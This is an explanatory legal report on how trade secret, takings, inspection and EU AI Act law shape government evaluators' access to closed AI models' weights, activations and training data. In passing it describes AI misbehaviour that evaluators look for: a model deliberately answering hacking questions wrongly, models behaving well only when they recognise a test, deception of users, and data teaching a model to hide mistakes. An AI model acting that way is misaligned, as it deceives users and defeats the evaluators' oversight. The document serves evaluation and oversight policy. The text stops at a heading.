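# Legal barriers to government evaluators' access to confidential AI model weights and training data

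## What government evaluators ask to see, and who holds it

Government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union test advanced AI models, mostly to learn whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some tests, which researchers call alignment evaluations, check whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. The companies that build the most capable American models keep the models' internals secret, so an evaluator sees only what a company agrees to show or the law requires it to show. The relevant rules are spread across the law on trade secrets, inspection powers, contracts, freedom of information, security clearance, export control, privacy, copyright and crime. Legislators wrote most of these rules long before such models existed, with the EU's AI Act the main exception.

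### Weights, activations and training data

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. During training, the model makes predictions, and after each one a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Companies keep the file on their own servers or on rented ones in a cloud provider's data centre. Customers send questions to those servers and get answers back without receiving the file.

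While a company holds the only copies of a model's weights, it can cut off any user at any time. It loses that control once someone else copies the file. The company may not even notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. The copy runs on any sufficiently powerful machine without a connection to the company, and nobody can prove that every duplicate has been deleted. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the file for public download, and Meta's takedown notices failed to remove it from circulation. A court can award damages after such a leak, but it cannot make the file secret again.

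Activations are the values a model computes while it processes a particular input. Each word passes through dozens of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of thousands of numbers. These lists are normally discarded once the model has answered. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, record them and sometimes change them partway through the computation to see how the answer changes. They need a machine that holds the weights to do this, but the company can own that machine.

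Training data is everything used to shape the model, including web text, books, computer code, ratings by paid workers, and examples written by other models. The related training records include the rules for filtering the data, logs of the training run, internal test results, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A checkpoint is as sensitive as the finished model because anyone who has it can run it. A company can usually decide who sees its weights, but its training data contains other people's books and personal details, and perhaps images that are illegal to possess, so the company's consent may not be enough to give evaluators access to the data.

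### Black box, grey box, white box

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of one) or the full text of its reasoning. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or alter the model's weights and activations, whether or not it receives a copy.

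Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model is deliberately giving wrong answers to questions about hacking. It shows the model four lines of code and asks which one contains a security flaw. The flaw is in line 3, but the model answers "line 1". A black-box evaluator sees only the wrong answer and can only ask again. A grey-box evaluator also sees that the model gave line 1 a probability of 51 per cent, line 3 a probability of 47 per cent, and the other two lines 1 per cent each, which is an odd spread for a model that is guessing. A white-box evaluator can look for a pattern in the activations that accompanies deliberate wrong answers on other questions. If it suppresses that pattern and the model then answers "line 3", it has good evidence for its suspicion.

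Writers define black-box and grey-box access differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to raw reasoning text as black-box. They classify fine-tuning (further training on data the evaluator chooses) and a limited view of activations as grey-box. Because definitions vary, a contract or statute that grants "grey-box access" without specifying what it includes guarantees rather little.

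Deeper access can put a company's confidential information at risk even if the company hands over no files. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can be enough to work out parts of a model's architecture, and that access to activations may let a determined evaluator reconstruct some of the weights. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think the risk can be managed, mainly by keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

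### The AL1 to AL3 scale

The same paper offers the most detailed public scale for describing what an outside evaluator gets. The scale has three dimensions: model access, which is the black-to-white range just described; model information, which is what the company discloses about its training data, deployment settings, own test results and safety measures; and time. Each access level (AL) includes everything in the level before it.

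| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use before release, with checkpoints, a version without training to refuse, raw reasoning text, and a switch for the safety filters | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; the standing instructions given to the model; the company's assertions about its own tests; details of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
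| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the safety filters' responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Tool and run-time settings; how the company ran its own tests; nothing more on training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients (how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed); fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator sets | A breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them; full internal test reports; safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

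The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as corresponding to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to something more innovative than either. Their interpretation does not bind the European Commission.

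The scale is limited for alignment work because it was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, which aim to find out what a model can do, and because it covers little training data. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more. AL3, the highest level, adds only a description of the datasets and the specific sets used for safety training. The paper mentions controlled querying of datasets as a form of comprehensive disclosure but leaves it out of its specification for AL3. Auditors who want to search the training data itself for content that could cause hidden behaviour or that breaks the law therefore need more access than AL3 provides.

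In practice, evaluators have often had less than the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them the British government's institute, had less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that until recently outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, a private evaluator, has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing is sound, because a test of the final version comes too late for anything that went wrong while the company was already using the model internally.

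### The three evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements it announced with developers earlier that year use the old name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the center had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on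 "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The page mentions backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, only in connection with adversaries' systems. It neither lists alignment evaluation of American models nor rules it out.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials cited in the report said the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account, of a plan to move three senior officials there. Companies may be less willing to show their secrets to a president's staff than to a standards agency.

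The US government also evaluates models through its intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers give the government access to models that meet it for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so outsiders could not check what access it provides for.

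The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025. No act of Parliament establishes it, so it works by agreement. Its stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is, and it has tested for misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, lists what the institute needs from a company: a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, the ability to turn safeguards off, fine-tuning through the company's interface, and regular talks with the company's own testers. The list does not include weights or training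 data, so at least at that stage, a refusal to hand over weights would not have blocked anything the institute said it needed.

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, which created it in 2024. It has no legal personality, so its formal decisions are the Commission's, and companies can challenge them in the EU's courts. In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff, many of them working on policy rather than testing. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and is the only one of the three with a statutory power to order access to a model.

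### Custody and access

An evaluator has custody when it holds its own copy of the weights or data on systems it runs. White-box work can be done without custody. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the model without copying the weights. Depth of access and custody are separate, so a company can grant one and refuse the other.

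Custody is not a problem for models whose weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI assessed the model without needing Z.ai's permission to download it. The legal difficulties concern closed models, and recent experiments with these bring evaluators to the company's site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a secure on-site environment for four private assessors. One of them, Apollo, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, so Charnock and colleagues' statement in January that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model may already be out of date. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme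 much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. No government takes part, but a government evaluator could work under the same arrangement.

Working on the developer's machines also has a drawback for the evaluator, because the developer can see the test questions and could train its next model to pass them. The AI Security Institute says one way to protect its tests is for the company to guarantee that it will not log them. The institute would not need this guarantee if it had custody of the model.

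### Four legal questions

Government evaluators face at least four separate legal obstacles to access, though arguments about access tend to treat them as one. A government body that overcomes one obstacle can still be blocked by another.

A government evaluator can demand the material only if a statute gives it the power of inspection. The AI Office has such a power, while CAISI and AISI can only ask. If Congress gave CAISI the power to compel access, trade secret law and the US Constitution would become relevant, because courts can treat the forced loss of a trade secret as a taking of private property, for which the government owes compensation.

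A company's consent is not always enough to let the state hold the material. Trade secret law sets the duties of whoever holds a secret and the consequences of disclosing it. Privacy, copyright and criminal law restrict who may keep training data, to protect people who are not party to the access agreement. Most of these rules restrict holding data more than viewing it, so an evaluator that leaves the data on the company's servers avoids many of them. EU and British privacy law can still apply, because it counts merely consulting personal data as processing.

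An agency may lawfully hold a file that some of its employees may not open. Security clearance rules determine who can see classified work, and US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague, even in the same building, as an export. Access agreements and internal rules can restrict access further. The AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups with named lists, and gives each main AI company and each pre-release test a code name.

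What an evaluator may publish depends on its agreement with the company, statutory secrecy duties and classification. Freedom-of-information law can also require an agency to release information it would rather withhold, subject to exemptions for trade secrets. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and ABC News reported that Congress began asking why in August 2026. In November, CAISI released a draft on how to measure the extra ability a person gains from using a model, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but it gives guidance on method rather than test results. CAISI could renegotiate a contract that prevents it from publishing its safety test results, but if they are classified, an official would have to declassify them. If neither restriction applies, CAISI could publish them.

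## Trade secret law: what it protects and what it costs the state to override

Companies protect the weights and training data of closed models mainly through trade secret law. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term, but it ends if the information becomes public. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it, but not someone who discovers the same information independently. Trade secret law doesn't prevent a company from showing its secrets to a government evaluator. It matters when the company refuses, or when the evaluator wants to share what it has learned.

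### What counts as a trade secret

The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court and shares its definition of a trade secret with a criminal law of 1996. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for these laws covers nearly any technical or business information, including formulas, compilations, processes and code, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, divides these conditions into three elements by listing actual secrecy separately.

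EU law has the same three elements. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that information be secret, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that whoever controls it have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Member states write the directive into national law and may protect secrets more strongly. Dubey (2026) finds that differences in national procedure leave significant legal uncertainty. Britain put the directive's definition into regulations in 2018 and kept them after leaving the EU.

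The weights of a closed model pass all three tests easily. Nobody outside the company knows them, and a rival who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it. Companies also restrict which employees can copy the file, although one that let hundreds of contractors download it would weaken its claim. Letting the public use the model does not reveal the weights. A rival can train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation, but the new model has different weights and similar behaviour. US law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret, so a company that wants to stop distillation relies largely on its terms of use. Published weights, such as those of GLM-5.2, are not secret and get no protection.

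Researchers have published many general techniques for training models, and no company can claim those as trade secrets. A company can still claim its exact settings, the order of its training stages and its record of what failed. The directive covers information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components", even if every component is public. Neither legal system treats an employee's general skill as a trade secret. A researcher who leaves a company for the AI Security Institute may use their general knowledge of training models, but not the details the former employer keeps secret.

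Datasets are harder to classify because much of their text comes from public web pages. A developer's selection of pages may still be a secret, even though each page is public. xAI, which develops the Grok models, makes the fullest public argument for this in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against California. It claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of court rulings, which many developers might collect from the courts' own websites while a few also use Justia, a legal information site. A rival that learned about the extra source could collect it too, ending the advantage. xAI also lists its precautions, which include confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and by time, and simulated break-ins.

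The argument for trade secret protection is strong for an unusual source or a clever filter and weaker for a dataset's size, since a rival learns little about the contents from a single total. Private material, such as workers' ratings and examples written by other models, has a better claim than a crawl of the web. In Europe, Margoni and King (2026) contrast the information the directive is suited to with "diffuse training corpora assembled from public sources". A training-data audit needs the whole collection, which has the best claim to secrecy, but the auditor's findings may reveal much less. For example, an auditor could report that 40 documents in a dataset of a billion teach a model to hide its mistakes without disclosing where the rest came from.

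A finding that a model deceives its users fits the American definition poorly. A rival could use the finding in advertising but not to build a better model, although the prompt that triggers the deception, or the method that exposed it, might have commercial value. The European Union's definition is broader. Under the directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the owner's business interests, as disclosure of an embarrassing test result could. The preamble also denies protection where disclosure serves the public interest by revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, but a misaligned model is not necessarily evidence of any of these.

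### When an official sees the secret

A company does not lose a trade secret simply by showing it to the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their property right when they disclose the secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. Protection therefore depends on whether the official who receives the secret has a duty of confidentiality. Congress has expressly provided that a company does not waive protection by giving a secret to the government for a prosecution under the trade secret chapter of the federal criminal code. That rule does not extend to voluntary model testing, so a careful company marks its files as confidential and gets a confidentiality agreement before giving evaluators access. The agreement is also evidence that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret.

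Black-box testing of a public model hardly raises a trade secret issue. According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the directive treats observing, studying or testing a publicly available product as lawful. But the preamble allows companies to restrict reverse engineering by contract, so an evaluator using an ordinary account still has to check the terms of use.

Section 1905 of the United States Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to leak confidential business information that they receive through their work. It covers trade secrets and a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", so a company need not prove every element of a trade secret to be protected. A convicted official loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. According to the Department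 of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the official knew that a law, regulation or official policy forbade the disclosure.

Section 1905 names federal employees and a few other groups, including private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but not ordinary contractors. If CAISI hired a private laboratory to examine activations, it would therefore need to impose a duty of confidentiality by contract. The section punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", so Congress can permit publication by statute. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a regulation can also authorise disclosure, provided Congress has given the agency power to make such rules. An agency's general power to manage its records is not enough. Without a statute of its own, CAISI would have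 to find that power in some other law before a regulation could authorise it to publish a company's secrets.

In the same case, the Court held that companies cannot sue under section 1905, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. If an official leaks the information, a prosecutor may charge them, but the company gets no compensation under section 1905.

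The Defend Trade Secrets Act offers a company little help against an American agency. Section 1833 exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" of federal, state and local government bodies. If CAISI examines a model lawfully, the developer cannot sue it under the act for learning a secret. The exemption does not give CAISI the right to enter a building or demand a file, because it covers only activity that is already lawful on other grounds.

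Section 1833 also protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect an engineer who fears that a model is concealing its aims but knows of no law that the company has broken. It also does not protect an engineer who takes the evidence to the British institute, because the only officials it covers are American.

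This chapter treats foreign evaluators differently. Its definition of a "foreign instrumentality" includes any agency that a foreign government controls. A person who knowingly copies a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit, faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Congress was targeting spies, not evaluators working with a company's permission, but the wording makes the limits of that permission important. If an agreement allows British staff to view activations on an American company's servers but not to save them, someone who saves them anyway risks prosecution as well as a claim for breach of contract.

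The European directive takes a simpler approach. Article 1 preserves any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. The preamble states that acquiring a secret is lawful whenever the law requires or permits it. A company therefore cannot refuse a valid order from the AI Office merely because the material is a trade secret. The directive creates no inspection power, and officials remain bound by their confidentiality duties, including those in the AI Act.

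### How a promise creates the property claim

*Monsanto* established that the constitutional rule on takings covers trade secrets, and that whether the government must pay depends on what the law promised when the company handed over its data.

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them in the United States. Registration required health, safety and environmental test data, which Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing. The company objected when Congress changed the law to let the Environmental Protection Agency publish such data and use it when considering rivals' applications. The Supreme Court divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted it.

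Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not guarantee confidentiality. Monsanto pointed to section 1905, which makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, but the Court held that this penalty was not a promise to the companies that submitted data. The government had long regulated pesticides, and companies knew it might decide to publish their data. Monsanto therefore could not reasonably have based its investment on an expectation of secrecy, and the government owed it nothing for data submitted before October 1972.

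Between October 1972 and September 1978, a company could mark its data as a trade secret, and the statute then barred the agency from disclosing the data or using it for another applicant without the company's consent. The Court held that this explicit guarantee gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation that the agency would honor it. If the agency broke the guarantee under the later law, it would be taking Monsanto's property, and the government would have to pay for it.

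The law changed again in 1978. Applicants now knew that the agency could publish their safety data, though generally not their manufacturing processes, and could use the data for rivals' applications under set conditions. Monsanto kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. The Court held that no taking occurs when a company knowingly accepts such conditions in exchange for registration, as long as they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

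Today's voluntary testing most resembles the middle period, if the agreements promise confidentiality. Suppose a developer gives CAISI details of its training data in 2026 under such a promise, and Congress orders CAISI to publish them in 2028. The developer would have a good claim for compensation. If Congress instead passed a law in 2027 giving notice that CAISI would publish the safety findings on any model submitted from then on, a developer that submitted a model in 2028 would have a much weaker claim. Promising confidentiality helps persuade companies to cooperate, but it also makes the government more likely to owe compensation if it publishes later. An agency that expects to publish test results should therefore say so before it receives the material.

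The comparison with pesticides is imperfect because Monsanto got something in return for its data: the registration it needed to sell its products. No American law requires a company to register a model before releasing it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special government benefit, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A statute that created a licence for the most capable models, with testing as a condition, would fit *Monsanto* better than a bare order to hand over data. Its defenders would still have to persuade a court that such models are closer to hazardous substances than to ordinary products.

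*Monsanto* also shows that a takings claim need not stop the government. The company had won an injunction in the lower court, but the Supreme Court vacated it because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that challenged a federal access law only as a taking might have to give evaluators access first and seek compensation later.

### Tobacco recipes and union organisers

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts scheme that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it thought publication could benefit public health. The lead opinion used the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's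 action. Publication would have made valuable recipes much easier to copy, and Massachusetts could show only that publication might do some good. The opinion also rejected the idea that the right to sell cigarettes in the state was a benefit for which companies had to give up their secrets.

The objection in that case was to publication. Federal law already required cigarette makers to report their ingredients to the health department, which received the lists without brand names and had to keep them confidential. An evaluator that examined a model's training data and published only its safety findings would be closer to the federal scheme than to the Massachusetts one.

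*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gave owners a stronger argument. California had allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the state had appropriated the farmers' right to exclude people from their land. This made it a "per se" taking, for which the state had to pay without any balancing of harms and benefits. A company could argue that an order giving evaluators access to its servers is also a per se taking, and that a trade secret consists of little more than the right to exclude.

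The best answer to that argument is in *Cedar Point* itself. Citing *Monsanto*, the Court said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when the government makes them a reasonable condition of a permit, licence or registration. It also exempted searches that the law has traditionally allowed, such as those under a valid warrant. A short inspection of a dangerous model by safety officials, under a licensing law, would probably fall within these exceptions. Without a licensing law, the government would need to rely on its search powers or argue that *Cedar Point* covers physical entry but not reading a file.

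An inspection scheme resembles the farm case more closely if the inspectors are private parties. The union organisers in that case were not officials and came for their own purposes. A statute that compelled OpenAI to host private assessors for four months, as it now does by agreement, would be easier to challenge than one that sent government employees for a week. A demand for custody would be riskier still, because the state would keep a working copy of the company's property. These are predictions from a case about farmland, and no appeals court appears to have applied it to the inspection of an AI model.

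Even if a company proves a taking, it may recover very little. The Supreme Court measures compensation by the owner's loss, and in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) it held that no compensation is due when that loss is zero. Suppose secrecy about a dataset is worth $500 million to its owner. If five officials search the data on the company's own servers and tell nobody, the owner keeps nearly all of that value. If the government instead publishes a list of the dataset's sources and rivals collect the same data within a month, the loss could approach $500 million.

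### California's training-data law and *xAI v. Bonta*

The leading case on AI training data concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers models released since January 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information or protected intellectual property, any cleaning the developer did, and any use of synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

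xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, that it is unconstitutionally vague, and that it takes property without compensation. On the last point xAI relied first on *Cedar Point*. A trade secret is the right to exclude others from information, it reasoned, so a law that forces the owner to publish the information appropriates the whole property. It argued in the alternative that the *Penn Central* test gives the same result. It had begun building models in early 2023, before any legislator had introduced the bill, and expected the law to protect its secrets. Publication would hand its advantage to competitors, and the law gave it no way to mark anything as confidential.

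In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts most of this. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and a summary at that level may contain no trade secret. Hattingh knows of no successful per se takings claim over a trade secret. The balancing argument is more conventional, but its strength depends on what a developer could reasonably expect in 2023. Hattingh argues that AI regulation was so new then that no company could assume it would stay free of disclosure rules. xAI's best point is that the law also applies to models already on the market, since a company cannot avoid a condition of sale imposed after the sale.

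OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue, which weakens xAI's case. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that both summaries are general, especially OpenAI's, and that xAI's claim would lose much of its force if California accepted them as sufficient. xAI had also posted a limited summary that it said revealed no secrets, but sued because the state might demand more. The vagueness that protects the companies also limits what an evaluator can learn, since an auditor told only that a model's data includes public web pages and synthetic examples has nothing to search.

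On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. According to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had pleaded its claim in general and abstract terms, and was unlikely to win the takings claim on the complaint as it stood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the First Amendment claim would succeed, but an injunction requires a higher likelihood.

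xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by November 28. The duty to post summaries remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case. California's lawyers told the court in July that the company had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply brief, filed in September, xAI argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns temporary relief only, so the takings question may stay open whichever side wins. The Ninth Circuit did reject drug makers' takings challenge to an Oregon price-reporting law in 2025. xAI distinguishes such laws because they require officials to decide case by case whether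 the public needs the information.

### Publication and confidential inspection

A law that requires a company to show its training data only to a regulator would avoid much of xAI's argument. Rivals would learn nothing, so the data would remain secret and the company would lose little that a court could value. xAI's complaint that it could not mark information as confidential would also no longer apply. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve part of the public interest behind AB 2013. A judge could still find that a particular demand went too far, especially if it included a copy of the weights, but *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* give a company much weaker grounds to object when nobody outside the government sees the material.

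Supporters of public disclosure think leaving the matter to officials gives up too much. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organisation's brief in the appeal, accuses large developers of acting as gatekeepers for information about how their systems work and affect people. In the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label that leaves the datasets and source code private. Hattingh adds that information about data sources could help outsiders judge whether someone might have planted material that makes a model unsafe, and that some risks become apparent only after publication. Public disclosure also lets people check the regulator, which matters when an agency has few staff or answers to politicians who favour the industry.

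xAI argues that companies will spend less on finding good data if competitors can copy the result. It also argues that consumers learn more from tests of a finished model than from a list of its training data, and points to the test results it publishes itself. This second argument is reasonable for a customer choosing a chatbot but weak for an alignment evaluator, who needs to know about behaviour that ordinary tests may miss, such as a hidden response to a rare phrase. The argument about incentives is also much weaker if the evaluator keeps the data secret.

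Security is a better reason to resist even confidential inspection, because each person given access to the weights is another possible source of a leak. This objection is strongest against government custody of the weights and much weaker against inspection on the company's own machines, where the company can log what the visitors do and prevent them from copying anything.

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish and keeps such information out of the state's own public reports. Sokhansanj says this lowers the risk of a takings claim but may weaken transparency. A company that chooses its own redactions has a reason to redact too much, and readers cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a valuable method or a worrying test result. A regulator that can see the full text could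 check. Judge Bernal's ruling suggests a fair standard for that check, under which the company must identify the particular secret, in confidence if necessary, and explain what a rival could do with it.

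## Legal powers to order access to a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can fine a company that refuses to give it access to one of these models. In the United States and Britain, CAISI and AISI still need the company's consent, although American senators and British ministers have proposed binding rules.

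### From information request to access order

The European procedure usually starts with a request for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the documentation the act already requires it to keep, and for "any additional information" the Commission needs to judge whether the company complies. The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office can first hold talks with the company, called a structured dialogue in the act.

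*Article 92*, on the European Commission's page, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may evaluate a model to check compliance, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model "with systemic risk" to investigate that risk. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as the training of every leading model now does. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, usually prompts such an investigation, but the office can begin one without an alert.

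The systemic-risk ground suits alignment evaluation better than the compliance ground. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. If the scientific panel warns that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the AI Office can investigate that as a loss-of-control risk without suspecting that the company has broken a rule. To use the compliance ground, it would have to name an obligation, ask the company about it, and find the answers inadequate.

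Once the Commission has a ground for requesting access, it can ask for access through an API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 101, it may fine a company that deliberately or negligently ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or withholds access. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

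Article 92 does not let officials seize a model, so access depends on whether the company would rather comply than pay a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September 2026 that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Losing the European market would cost most developers more than the fine.

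### What an access order can cover

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" could be read very broadly or very narrowly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) resolved much of this ambiguity. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An order may now include access to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone is interacting with the model. It may also include every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the regulation allows orders to go further than that.

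The regulation does not define "system state", but the phrase most naturally includes a model's activations. If it does, the Commission could order the kind of access that interpretability research needs. The comparison with employees is just as useful to an evaluator, because a company can hardly claim that it cannot provide a tool its own researchers use every day. On paper, an order could go beyond AL3, the deepest level on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

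The Commission must specify the components it wants, the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a company that granted access and then throttled it could make a thorough test impossible. A test that needs 100,000 conversations takes about a week at ten a minute and less than two hours at a thousand a minute. The regulation forbids any constraint that would "materially impede" the evaluation.

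It is less clear whether the Commission can demand custody of the weights. The regulation mentions access to them but not a copy. The Commission could argue that its right to specify the technical means includes the right to have the weights delivered as a file. A company would reply that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and that evaluators can do nearly all of their work on its servers. The company has the better argument as long as its servers give evaluators what they need.

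The Commission may also require a company to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This addresses AISI's worry about developers keeping its test questions. But a company also uses logs to detect anyone copying its weights, such as a dishonest official or a thief with an official's password. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for a compromise in which the company stops recording prompts and answers but still measures how much data leaves the server.

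### Do the powers reach training data?

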